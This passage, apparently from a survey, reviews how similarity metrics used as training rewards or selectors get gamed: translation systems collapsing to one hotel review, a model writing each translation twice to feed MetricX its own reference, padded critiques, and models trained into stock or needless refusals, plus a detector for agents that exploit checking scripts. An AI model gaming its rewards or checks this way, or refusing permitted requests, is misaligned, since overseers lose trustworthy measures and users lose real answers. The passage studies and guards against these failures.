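The English-to-German results differ greatly between metrics. BLEU was 28.4 before fine-tuning, and the values after fine-tuning can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Metric used for training | Change in that metric | BLEU afterwards | Change in COMET |
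|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 28.4 | 0% |
| BERTScore | +1% | 28.6 | +5% |
| COMET | +13% | 24.2 | +13% |
| UniTE, reference only | +19% | 19.4 | +3% |
| UniTE, source and reference | +22% | 17.3 | −4% |
| BLEURT | +15% | 0.0 | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | 0.0 | −574% |

BLEU did not improve because Yan and colleagues had already used it to pick the best system from the first stage. BERTScore also stopped improving after a few hundred steps at most, and the other scores did not get worse.

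Comparing embeddings does not always lead to collapse, since BERTScore compares them and systems trained to maximise it did not collapse. BERTScore compares embeddings token by token, and a single fixed sentence cannot match the tokens of every reference. BLEURT is a trained network with no such constraint. But COMET and UniTE are also trained networks, and systems trained to maximise them did not collapse in any of the six directions.

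COMET and UniTE scores rose, but BLEU scores fell. Yan and colleagues suggest that the systems began producing translations that were close to the reference in meaning but used different words. That would be harmless, but a lower BLEU score can also mean worse translations, and only human ratings could show which happened.

The target language mattered as well. These are the results of training on BLEURT in all six directions:

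| Direction | Change in BLEURT | BLEU before and after | Steps to the highest BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | 28.4 → 0.0 | 5,750 |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | 37.2 → 1.2 | 3,500 |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | 28.7 → 14.0 | 1,400 |
| German to English | +0.4% | 31.4 → 31.0 | 100 |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | 45.4 → 42.2 | 550 |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | 38.1 → 36.7 | 250 |

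For translation into English, COMET and UniTE rose with BLEURT, but BLEURT peaked early and gained very little. These runs therefore show only that training did not find a universal English translation, and a longer or different search might find one.

### Why universal translations exist

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the training data. The English-German corpus contains many hotel reviews, with recurring sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable". Minimum risk training can only reward outputs that are among the candidates, and text that is common in the corpus is more likely to be among them. They suggest that BLEURT scores such text too highly because its own training examples, many of them artificial, come from the same kind of corpus.

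The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, because the researchers found the reviews in the corpus but did not remove them and retrain the system. The reviews also cannot fully explain the collapse, since the German-to-English system learned from the same corpus and did not collapse. Something about how BLEURT scores German must also contribute. BLEURT may have learned from more human ratings of English than of other languages, but the researchers did not test this.

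Yan and colleagues blame the design of BARTScore for the collapse in training. The metric gives high scores to text to which a language model assigns high probability, and simple repetition is very probable. The German-to-English system trained on BARTScore often just repeated "Mallorca!". The collapse occurred in five of the six translation directions, which fits a fault in the metric better than a fault in one corpus. They also tried a version of BARTScore that measures how probable the reference is, given the translation. That version had a different loophole, universal suffixes, which are strings that can follow a correct translation without lowering its score.

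For translation out of English, BARTScore compared the output with the source sentence instead of the reference. Therefore, only its failures on German-to-English and Chinese-to-English translation are failures of a metric that measures similarity to a reference.

### Keeping the reference in the loss and combining metrics

One remedy keeps part of the original training objective:

loss = λ × risk + (1 − λ) × (−log P(y | x))

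The second term is large when the system gives the human translation a low probability, as it must if it writes hotel reviews instead. If the average probability of the reference's tokens falls from 0.5 to 0.001, this term rises from 0.69 to 6.9 per token. Yan and colleagues tested the remedy on the English-German system trained on BLEURT and got the best results with λ at 0.6 or 0.4. At those values, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable and the learned metrics rose. Stopping the original training before the collapse gave larger gains in BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, but BLEU and BERTScore fell.

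They also trained on two metrics at once. If the hotel review scores 0.87 on BLEURT but 0.10 on the other metric, its average is lower than that of a decent translation scoring 0.75 and 0.60. Adding BERTScore to BLEURT prevented the collapse and improved COMET and UniTE. Combining BLEURT with COMET raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5 per cent, while BLEU and BERTScore held steady. Training on COMET alone had raised COMET by 13 per cent and UniTE by 10 to 11 per cent, but had lowered BLEU by 15 per cent. With either combination, the outputs were as varied as the human translations.

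The higher UniTE scores are weak evidence that the translations improved. UniTE and COMET are built on the same pretrained language model, and Yan and colleagues found that the scores of metrics with a shared base tend to rise and fall together. They acknowledge that their method cannot reveal a defect that all the metrics share.

### A model that supplied its own reference

Training on newer metrics can fail just as badly. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained language models to translate between many languages, including some with few human translations. They had no reference translations, so they used scores from MetricX as the reward. MetricX is a learned metric from Google that can score a translation against its source sentence instead of a reference. The training generates eight translations of each sentence and makes those with above-average rewards more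 probable, much like minimum risk training.

A model with half a billion parameters, trained to maximise its MetricX score, learned to write every translation twice. MetricX accepts an optional reference after the translation, so the second copy apparently served as a perfectly matching reference. Larger models did not do this, but one of them, the eight-billion-parameter LLaMAX, began to answer in the wrong language.

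Liu and colleagues therefore added two checks. If a language detector finds the wrong language, the reward is −25, the lowest possible MetricX score. Otherwise

reward = MetricX score + 20 × word-alignment F1

The F1 value is high if most words in the source have a counterpart with a similar embedding in the translation, and vice versa, so it falls when the model omits or adds content. The table shows the effect on LLaMAX. SpBLEU is a multilingual version of BLEU, and xCOMET is a newer metric related to COMET. Liu and colleagues gave translations in the wrong language the lowest xCOMET score.

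| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX and both checks | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The human translations averaged 62 tokens. With only the language check, the model padded its translations. Their spBLEU score fell well below its starting value, but they scored slightly higher on xCOMET than translations from the full reward. A developer who used xCOMET, a second learned metric, to choose between the two rewards would have chosen the wrong one.

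The word-alignment check can also be gamed, because words copied from the source align perfectly with themselves. Liu and colleagues therefore had to mask passages in other languages before computing it. Raising the weight from 20 to 25 lowered spBLEU on validation data from 19.7 to 16.7.

Human judges preferred translations from the model trained with the combined reward more often than those from the original model. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translations in 42 per cent of cases and the original model's in 24 per cent. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51 and 10 per cent.

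### Choosing among translations with COMET

A similarity score can distort translations even without any training. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, an ordinary system generates many translations of a sentence, and a metric picks the one most similar to all the others. If u is the metric, the program chooses the candidate c with the highest value of

average, over all samples c′, of u(x, c, c′)

Minimum Bayes risk decoding samples many translations of a sentence and selects the one that a metric scores as most similar to the others, which stand in for the missing reference. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) generated 100 translations of each test sentence, working between German and English, and compared the choices of several metrics. In one example, a musician left a band in 1970, but the translation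 selected using COMET gave the year as 1980. In another, the name of Algeria's President Tebboune became "Tebboene".

They checked by hand every number that a program had flagged as wrong. The share of numbers with a genuine error depended strongly on the metric that chose the translations:

| Metric used to choose | Numbers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++, which counts shared characters and words | 4.6% |
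| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

To find the cause, Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to human translations and measured how far the 2020 version's score fell. For translations into English, replacing one digit of a number lowered the score by 0.024 on average, while replacing one letter of a random noun lowered it by 0.270. Two correct human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111. A wrong year therefore changes the score less than an ordinary difference in wording, and a smooth translation with a wrong year can easily score higher than a correct but slightly awkward one. The gap between digits and nouns remained when they compared translations with real references instead of samples.

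They then retrained COMET on its original 640,000 examples plus about 61,000 with altered numbers or names and lower ratings. This helped only partly, as even with the largest rating penalty, COMET remained less sensitive to a replaced digit than to a misspelt noun. When used to select translations, the retrained version still matched fewer numbers correctly than BLEU did.

These results concern one metric and one language pair. Ordinary decoding, which searches for a highly probable translation without a metric, got more numbers right than any of the selection methods. COMET's weakness may therefore do little harm when it is only used to grade such translations, but it becomes serious when COMET is used to choose from a hundred samples, some of which contain wrong numbers.

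### When the same metric tunes and judges

Developers also use metrics to filter training data and to pick the best of several outputs, and then often report results on the same metric. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They had a strong translation model produce 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence and used different metrics to select among them.

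| Metric used to choose | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 87.2 | 72.9 |
| BLEU | 44.3 | 87.2 | 72.8 |
| COMET | 40.2 | 88.4 | 72.6 |
| BLEURT | 39.1 | 87.1 | 74.3 |

COMET and BLEURT each gave the highest scores to the translations they had selected, and scored the other's selections slightly below the unselected translations. A COMET gain of this size usually means that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90 per cent of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that this overstates the improvement when COMET selected the translations. Some of the improvement may still be real, since people have generally preferred translations chosen by learned metrics to ordinary ones. Using a metric to filter training data distorted the scores much less than using it to choose outputs.

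Switching to another metric does not fully solve the problem. In the other three language directions that Pombal and colleagues tested, the learned metrics all showed an improvement after selection, but they were trained on similar data and may share the same biases. The same problem occurs with language-model judges. When the judge Prometheus 2 selected Chinese-to-English translations, its average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8. Some researchers now use wider checks. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used one metric to select translations and five others to evaluate them, and added human ratings for English to Japanese.

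Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the inflated scores. They modelled how COMET relates to other metrics on translations that no metric had selected, then used this to predict what COMET should be for the selected ones. The correction raised a measure of agreement with human rankings from 0.678 to 0.685 for comparisons between strong systems, but agreement over all systems stayed at 0.828. A better selection method may help more. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports that round-robin voting between candidates correlates much better with human judgements than standard methods do, although this is the developers' own assessment.

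The effect is large enough to change competition results. In 2024, at WMT, the field's main annual contest, a system that used COMET to choose its translations ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation. In 2025, the organisers averaged scores from three learned metrics and two language-model judges for most languages. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) cautions that some entrants had optimised for these metrics, and that some had used the judging method itself as a reward.

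The seven-billion-parameter system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair in the automatic ranking, but did considerably worse than the top systems when professional annotators marked the errors (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and won in 14 language pairs.

In the preliminary scores for English to Egyptian Arabic, averaging hid a disagreement between the learned metrics and the language-model judges. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored higher than Gemini on all three learned metrics, for example 0.388 to 0.267 on xCOMET. But both judges scored Gemini higher, with GPT-4.1 giving it 84.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0. Averaging all five put Shy-hunyuan-MT first and Gemini eighth.

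## Similarity as a reward for language models

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train language models. The model tries out answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This works best when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or computer code. No program can check whether a headline or a critique is good, so in 2025 and 2026 some researchers went back to rewarding answers that resemble a reference answer.

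Developers could instead ask another language model whether an answer is good, but a reference can make that judgement more accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, using 49 critiques they had labelled as sound or flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 36 correctly when it judged the critiques directly. When it compared each critique's main points with those of a human critique, the resulting similarity scores classified 45 correctly. For the cheaper GPT-5-mini, the numbers were 24 and 42. The gap is large for both models, though the sample is small.

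### One training step

Three of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Like the translation training with MetricX, it samples a group of answers to each prompt, often eight, and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. How strongly it does so depends on each answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Answers with a negative advantage become less likely. A cap on the size of each update keeps training stable, usually together with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

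Suppose four answers have similarities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.60 to the reference. The mean is 0.70 and the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Four answers with similarities of 0.609, 0.607, 0.606 and 0.606 would get the same advantages, although such small differences probably reflect only wording. GRPO can therefore magnify noise when all the answers are about equally good. A yes-or-no threshold avoids this, because answers on the same side of it get the same reward.

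### Padding and repetition in critiques

Wang and colleagues wanted to train generative reward models, which compare two answers to a request, write a critique and name the better answer. Developers usually reward such a model only for picking the right answer, but a guess is right half the time. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26 per cent of its correct verdicts. Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for resembling a human critique:

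- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the similarity is above 0.5

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1. A language model extracts the points in both critiques and matches them, so the score is based on shared arguments instead of shared words.

They first measured similarity by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. In the test on 49 critiques, recall had been the most accurate measure, with 46 right. But when they used it as the training reward, the model wrote too many critiques. The reward rose while benchmark performance fell.

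Recall invites this because a wrong or trivial point costs nothing, while every extra point might match one of the human's. F1 penalises padding, since each unmatched point lowers precision. Suppose the human critique makes four points:

| Model's critique | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three points, all matching | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Twenty points, four matching | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
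| Four points, two matching | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same four, with each matching point written five times | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The twenty-point critique ranks first by recall and last by F1. But F1 can also be gamed, by repeating matching points. The last row assumes that every copy of a matching point counts towards precision, which gives 10 matches out of 12 and lifts a mediocre critique's F1 over the threshold of 0.5.

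Something similar happened when Wang and colleagues trained on F1 for longer. The model repeated identical critiques, its outputs became far too long, and the similarity reward kept rising while the reward for correct verdicts fell. They then told the matching model to check first whether the critique repeats the same arguments. They describe both failures only in words, so it is unclear how severe they were or how long the repaired reward would keep working.

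The final system did improve on training with verdicts alone. Only part of the training data came with human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the reward for the rest. For the seven-billion-parameter version, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 61.6 to 63.4 per cent. (The paper lists 64.8, but its figures for the seven benchmarks average 63.4.)

A coding test gives better evidence because it runs the programs instead of asking a judge. When the system trained with human critiques chose the best of eight programs, 86.0 per cent of its choices passed. For the system trained on verdicts alone, 75.0 per cent passed, slightly worse than using a single program without selection (77.1 per cent).

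### BERTScore against questions about content

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, compared a similarity reward with rewards based on content. They trained a model to reconstruct a short text from another model's activations, so people can read what those activations contain. The model wrote eight reconstructions of each text. The researchers used a reward to pick the best and the worst, then trained the model to prefer the best using direct preference optimization.

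One reward was BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by their embeddings. For the content rewards, a language model answered a question using only the reconstruction, and a judge checked the answer against the original text. "Gist" questions were about the main idea, and "detail" questions were mostly about a particular fact. The table shows the results after one round of training.

| Reward | BERTScore | Gist score | Detail score |
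|---|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist questions | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail questions | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training with BERTScore as the reward improved almost nothing, including BERTScore itself. This is not a typical case of Goodhart's law, because the score never rose. The model had already been trained to reproduce the original texts word for word, which may have left little room for BERTScore to improve. Rewarding overlap in names and numbers also had little effect, raising that overlap from 0.232 to 0.242.

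The content rewards worked much better by their own measure. However, the same model, Qwen3-32B, answered and judged the questions in both training and testing, so the gains could partly reflect answers that suit this model. Training on gist questions also reduced the overlap in names and numbers to 0.201, a sign of damage.

Zhao and colleagues tested a Llama model on new kinds of text, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and confirmed part of the improvement. The model had been trained for four rounds on a mixture of gist, detail and name-and-number rewards. Its score for conveying the intent of harmful requests rose from 0.64 to 0.77. On summaries of patient notes, however, the share of ages that were right to within two years fell from 49 to 27 per cent. Accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96 to 70 per cent, the same as the question-answering model achieved with no text.

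### Rewards for refusing

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images and should refuse risky requests. It compares three rewards, two of which include a similarity score.

The simplest reward looks for refusal phrases and gives points that depend on the label of the request:

| Request | Refusal | Answer |
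|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

This reward does not compare the answer with a reference answer, so its failures are not failures of a similarity metric. Yao and colleagues deliberately made it favour refusals. Their main training set had 415 benign requests, 234 risky ones and no ambiguous ones. A model that refused everything would score +0.12 points on average, while one that answered everything would score −0.12. A model that cannot tell risky requests from benign ones therefore does better by always refusing.

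The next reward adds similarity to a reference answer:

reward = 0.5 × points for refusing or answering + 3 × √coverage + small adjustments

Coverage is another form of recall, counted in words. The adjustments include a penalty of 0.01 per word, which is too weak to stop padding. Raising coverage from 25 to 50 per cent adds 0.62 to the reward, enough to offset the penalty on 62 extra words.

The last reward also gives credit for naming objects in the image and penalizes words found in neither the reference nor the list of objects.

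To grade the trained models, Yao and colleagues asked a large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, whether each answer showed reward hacking. The instructions describe needless refusals, collapse into a short stock refusal and generic answers that ignore the question. A justified refusal does not count. No people checked the grades. The table gives the share of answers that the judge called hacking:

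| Model size (parameters) | Refusal phrases only | With overlap with a reference answer | With overlap with image objects too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

There was less reward hacking at every model size when the reward included word overlap with a reference answer. However, Yao and colleagues also changed the points for refusing and answering, which may explain part of the improvement. Under the new points, and before counting overlap, a model that always refuses scores −0.12 and one that always answers scores −0.13, so the advantage of refusing has nearly disappeared. Even with the overlap reward, 26 per cent of the largest model's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning, although the average improved slightly.

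Rewarding overlap with the list of objects made hacking slightly more common. A model can earn this reward by mentioning a knife in the picture without understanding what the knife has to do with the question. In a separate experiment on charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the word list with a judgement by Qwen3-VL-235B, and hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. They conclude that the reliability of the check is what matters. But the task also changed, and the same model supplied both the reward and the final grades.

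A separate stress test addresses collapse into a stock refusal most directly. Its reward gives 5 points for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" and 1 point for other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot". All other answers get −1, whatever the request, and long answers lose points. The judge classified 48 to 53 per cent of answers as hacking after training with GRPO. The figure was 67 to 68 per cent with RLOO, a related method that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. With RLOO at eight billion parameters, 86 per cent of the answers to benign requests got worse.

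The share of stock refusals may have been even higher, since refusing a risky request does not count as hacking. But this reward is explicitly for producing one fixed sentence, so the result shows how fast different training methods exploit a bad reward, not how often ordinary similarity rewards lead to collapse.

### Teaching a model Tibetan

Similarity rewards worked better in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. The "alignment tax" in the title is the loss of other abilities when a model learns something new.

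The model first learned from 5,000 examples in the ordinary way, by imitating the reference text. It then trained with GRPO on the remaining examples. The reward used the cosine similarity s between the output and the reference, computed by an encoder that the researchers had adapted to Tibetan and Chinese:

similarity reward = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ) / (1 − τ) otherwise

The threshold τ corresponds to the quality reached after the first stage. The paper gives no value for τ, but the average similarity at that point was 0.56 for translation. If τ were 0.56, an output with a similarity of 0.56 or below would receive a reward of 0, one at 0.78 would receive 0.5, and a perfect match would receive 1.

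GRPO cancels out much of this rescaling. If all the answers in a group are above the threshold and nothing else in the reward varies, subtracting τ and dividing by 1 − τ leaves their advantages unchanged. But the formula removes differences between answers below the threshold, so the model doesn't learn to prefer one poor answer to another. The rescaling also makes similarity count for more when combined with other rewards.

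Here the other reward was a language check, because the encoder can give a high score to text that mixes Tibetan and Chinese. The total was 1.5 times the similarity reward, plus 1 if the output stayed in the right language. This formula doesn't make the check a hard constraint, although Zhang and colleagues call it one. A mixed-language output with a similarity reward of 0.8 gets a total of 1.2, while a pure Tibetan headline whose similarity is below the threshold gets only 1.0.

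The table compares the result with the starting point and with ordinary training on all the data. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure word overlap, which was not part of the reward.

| Training | Translation: BLEU | Translation: similarity | Headlines: ROUGE-L | Headlines: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.395 | 0.559 | 0.220 | 0.577 |
| Similarity reward | 0.452 | 0.716 | 0.253 | 0.640 |
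| Ordinary training on all the data | 0.601 | 0.828 | 0.310 | 0.650 |

The similarity reward improved results on both tasks, as judged by a measure the reward did not include, whereas training on BLEURT reduced BLEU to zero because the model produced the same translation for every input. Ordinary training did better than the similarity reward on every measure, including similarity.

GPT-5.2 compared pairs of outputs without being told which system wrote them. For translation, it chose the output from ordinary training in 59.2 per cent of cases and the output from training with the similarity reward in 33.5 per cent. For headlines, it chose the similarity reward's output in 51.2 per cent of cases and ordinary training's in 35.1 per cent. This may be because an article can have many good headlines, so imitating a single reference exactly is less useful. No Tibetan speakers rated the outputs,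 and the study does not show how well GPT-5.2 reads Tibetan.

The similarity reward's clearest advantage was that the model forgot less. After translation training with the reward, it scored 47.0 on a Chinese reading test, compared with 41.8 after ordinary training. After headline training, the scores were 45.1 and 44.2. But the reward may not be the cause, because reinforcement learning also used a learning rate 40 times lower and went through its data once instead of three times. Smaller updates may not be the whole explanation either, since the two translation models' predictions on Chinese text differed from the original model's by about the same amount on average.

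### Similarity as a penalty

A similarity score can also penalise an output for resembling something undesirable. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained models to answer multiple-choice medical questions. The models were supposed to reason inside a marked section before answering, but some put only the answer in that section.

Tarek and Beheshti wrote a list of phrases that give away an answer, such as "the correct answer is". An encoder compares the whole reasoning section with each phrase. If the highest cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals that similarity. Otherwise, it is 0. A separate penalty applies to long text before the reasoning section, and the model earns a point for each correct answer in the right format. They report less reward hacking and good accuracy compared with the baselines.

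Under this design, the model cannot earn anything by copying a reference, but it can still avoid the penalty by giving the answer away in words unlike those on the list. In the paper's example, the reasoning section contains only the statement that the most appropriate treatment is a certain kind of eye drops. This means much the same as "the correct answer is", but its embedding probably also reflects eye drops and treatment, which could lower the similarity. Conversely, short but genuine reasoning might be penalised because it ends in a phrase from the list.

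### Why some rewards held up

These studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause of success, but some tested parts of their own designs. In Wang and colleagues' study, the F1 score was correct for 42 of the 49 critiques when GPT-5-mini compared only the main points of each critique, and for 38 when it included minor complaints. A reward for matching every complaint in the reference would also teach a model to nitpick.

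Extra conditions on the reward also affected training. When Wang and colleagues rewarded similarity even if the verdict was wrong, average accuracy fell from 63.4 to 62.8 per cent, and similarity to the human critiques stagnated or fell late in training. In the Tibetan study, the language check had a much larger effect. A reward that combined BLEU with embedding similarity led to an average similarity of 0.23 without the check and 0.62 with it. Dropping BLEU but keeping the language check raised the average to 0.72, but this comparison favours the embedding reward because the outcome measure is also embedding similarity.

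Longer training gives a model more time to find loopholes and can make a learned reward less accurate. When Wang and colleagues stopped updating the model that predicted their reward, its accuracy declined as the critiques changed. Updating it throughout training kept its accuracy high.

Developers can stop training before the damage spreads, but only if they measure something that reveals it. Wang and colleagues saw it in the falling reward for correct verdicts. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to reconstruct texts from Llama's activations. The share of highly repetitive outputs rose from 1.5 per cent to 10.8 per cent after one round of preference training and to 36.6 per cent after four, while the content scores kept improving.

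## How to test whether a similarity score tracks the behaviour

Psychologists measure things they cannot check directly, such as personality, and say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply the idea to AI benchmarks, where it means how strongly a score supports a claim about the target property. With a team of 29 experts, they reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52).

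The eight tests below run roughly from cheap to expensive. A developer whose score fails an early one can often skip the rest.

### 1. Define the property without the score

The developer writes down a criterion for the target property that a person could apply without seeing the score, such as "The answer tells the patient not to combine the two drugs." A criterion like "The answer is close to the approved answer" is unusable because it makes the score right by definition. Two people then label the same outputs independently. If they often disagree, their labels are too unreliable to test the score against.

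This step identifies scores that measure a related property instead of the intended one, such as the presence of refusal phrases instead of safety, or closeness to a document instead of truth. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. They give harmlessness as an example. They recommend stating what the definition leaves out and measuring its components separately. A medical chatbot can be unsafe by giving dangerous advice or by withholding urgent advice, and a single reference answer may cover only one of these failures.

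A good definition is no evidence that the score follows it.

### 2. Compare groups known to have and lack the property

With labelled outputs, the developer can compute the score's AUC and its false positive rate at the cut-off they intend to use. The test can also compare groups of whole models. Dorna and colleagues, for example, tested measures of unlearning on 60 models with known training histories.

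A high AUC can mislead if the groups differ in something besides the behaviour. Sinha's detector looked perfect on swapped answers because those answers were about the wrong subject. The safest comparison uses two answers to the same question, of similar length and from the same model.

If labels are scarce, the developer can compare the score with other measures. The score has convergent validity if it ranks systems much as other measures of the same property do, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of different properties. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked both in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then excluded eight benchmarks that were saturated or too sensitive to answer format. Benchmarks labelled as measuring refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often ranked the models quite differently from others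 with the same label, and some correlations were negative.

BBQ, a popular test of social bias, failed the discriminant check. Its accuracy ranking of models correlated more strongly with rankings from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

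Desai and colleagues caution that safety benchmarks can agree weakly even when none of them is badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several separate things. Strong agreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are well made either, since two measures can share a fault.

### 3. Set minimal pairs against paraphrases

The developer takes a set of texts and writes two versions of each, a faithful paraphrase and a near-copy with a small edit that reverses the target property. The result is the share of texts for which the paraphrase scores closer to the original than the near-copy does. Frias found that word overlap strongly influences the scores, so it helps to include some texts whose paraphrase and near-copy share equally many words with the original.

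*Safe-Embed* shows how close such near-copies can be. Some filters store the embeddings of known unsafe prompts and block any new prompt that comes too close to one. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, examined 11 encoders with this use in mind. They told GPT-4 to change a small part of each of 939 unsafe prompts and so produce five safe ones. For each unsafe prompt, they recorded the similarity of the closest of the five. They also corrected for the high scores that some encoders give to unrelated texts:

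normalised similarity = (cosine − average for random pairs) / (1 − average for random pairs)

A normalised value of 0 means no closer than a random pair, and 1 means the same direction. The averages ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, so on every encoder the closest safe prompt was nearer to an exact copy than to an unrelated text. On ST5-Base, random pairs had an average cosine of 0.72, so its normalised value of 0.68 corresponds to a cosine of 0.91. On SBERT-all, the same normalised value corresponds to a cosine of 0.71. A filter that blocks everything above a cosine of 0.9 would probably reject many safe prompts with ST5-Base and few with SBERT-all.

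The type of edit also mattered. Kim and colleagues compared 250 safe prompts, from XSTest, with unsafe counterparts:

| What separates the safe prompt from the unsafe one | Average normalised similarity |
|---|---|
| A question about historical facts or one that invites a biased opinion | 0.64 |
| A safe context, such as stealing a car in a video game | 0.59 |
| The target, such as gutting a fish or a human | 0.49 |
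| A figure of speech or a literal threat | 0.36 |

These results cover only half of the test, because a filter's usefulness also depends on how high a reworded unsafe prompt scores. Some of the near-copies were also not minimal edits. In one published example, a question about causing the most pain to a human became a question about the best methods for pain relief. Smaller edits would probably have scored higher.

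Minimal pairs cover only the edits somebody thought of. They also don't show how often a real system makes such errors, so a score can fail this test badly and still catch most of the mistakes that occur in practice.

### 4. Run blind systems and constant outputs

An input-blind baseline is a system that doesn't receive the information the task requires. If it scores nearly as well as the full system, the score hardly depends on that information, as with the planner without cameras. For a chatbot, the developer can score answers from a model that wasn't given the question, or try to predict the safety label from the prompt alone. Answer length is another useful baseline, as in Kadadekar's study.

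A constant output takes even less work to test. The developer scores one fixed text against every reference. This text could be an empty answer, "I don't know", a stock refusal, or the answer that scored best on some other question. Testing BLEURT with the hotel review would have exposed its flaw at once, but a short list of fixed texts seldom includes such an output.

The blind system has to be trained properly, because otherwise a low score may only reflect poor training. Even if a well-trained blind system scores badly, this shows only that the score depends on the input, not that it depends on the right part.

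### 5. Swap the reference

If a score measures similarity to a reference, changing the reference should change it. There are three useful swaps:

- A reference from a different question. The score should fall sharply.
- Another correct reference in different words. The score should hardly move.
- A wrong or unsafe reference on the same subject. The score of a good answer should fall.

Most scores pass the test of swapping the reference for one from a different question, since a change of subject is easy to detect. The most informative test is to swap in a wrong reference on the same subject. If a correct answer about warfarin scores 0.88 against the approved advice and 0.89 against the same advice with "not" removed, the score is measuring the subject.

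Swapping also shows how much a result depends on the choice of reference. Kadadekar recommends that anyone who reports similarity to safe responses also name the unsafe or unlabelled responses that give the score its direction.

Swaps show whether a score responds to the reference. If the reference is wrong or incomplete, a score can pass all three swaps and still reward the wrong answer.

### 6. Remove surface cues

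A score may depend on a cue that merely accompanies the target property. To test this, the developer removes the suspected cue and recomputes the AUC.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, did this with a detector for AI agents that cheat on command-line tasks, for example by finding and exploiting the script that checks their work. A small encoder embeds the record of an agent's run, including its written reasoning, its commands and the computer's output. Training places runs with similar labels close together, and a linear classifier then uses the embedding to estimate the probability of cheating.

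| Detector | AUC | Cheating caught when 5% of other runs are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with the reasoning | 0.95 | 83% |
| Trained with the reasoning, tested without it | 0.62 | 9% |
| Trained and tested without the reasoning | 0.76 | 23% |

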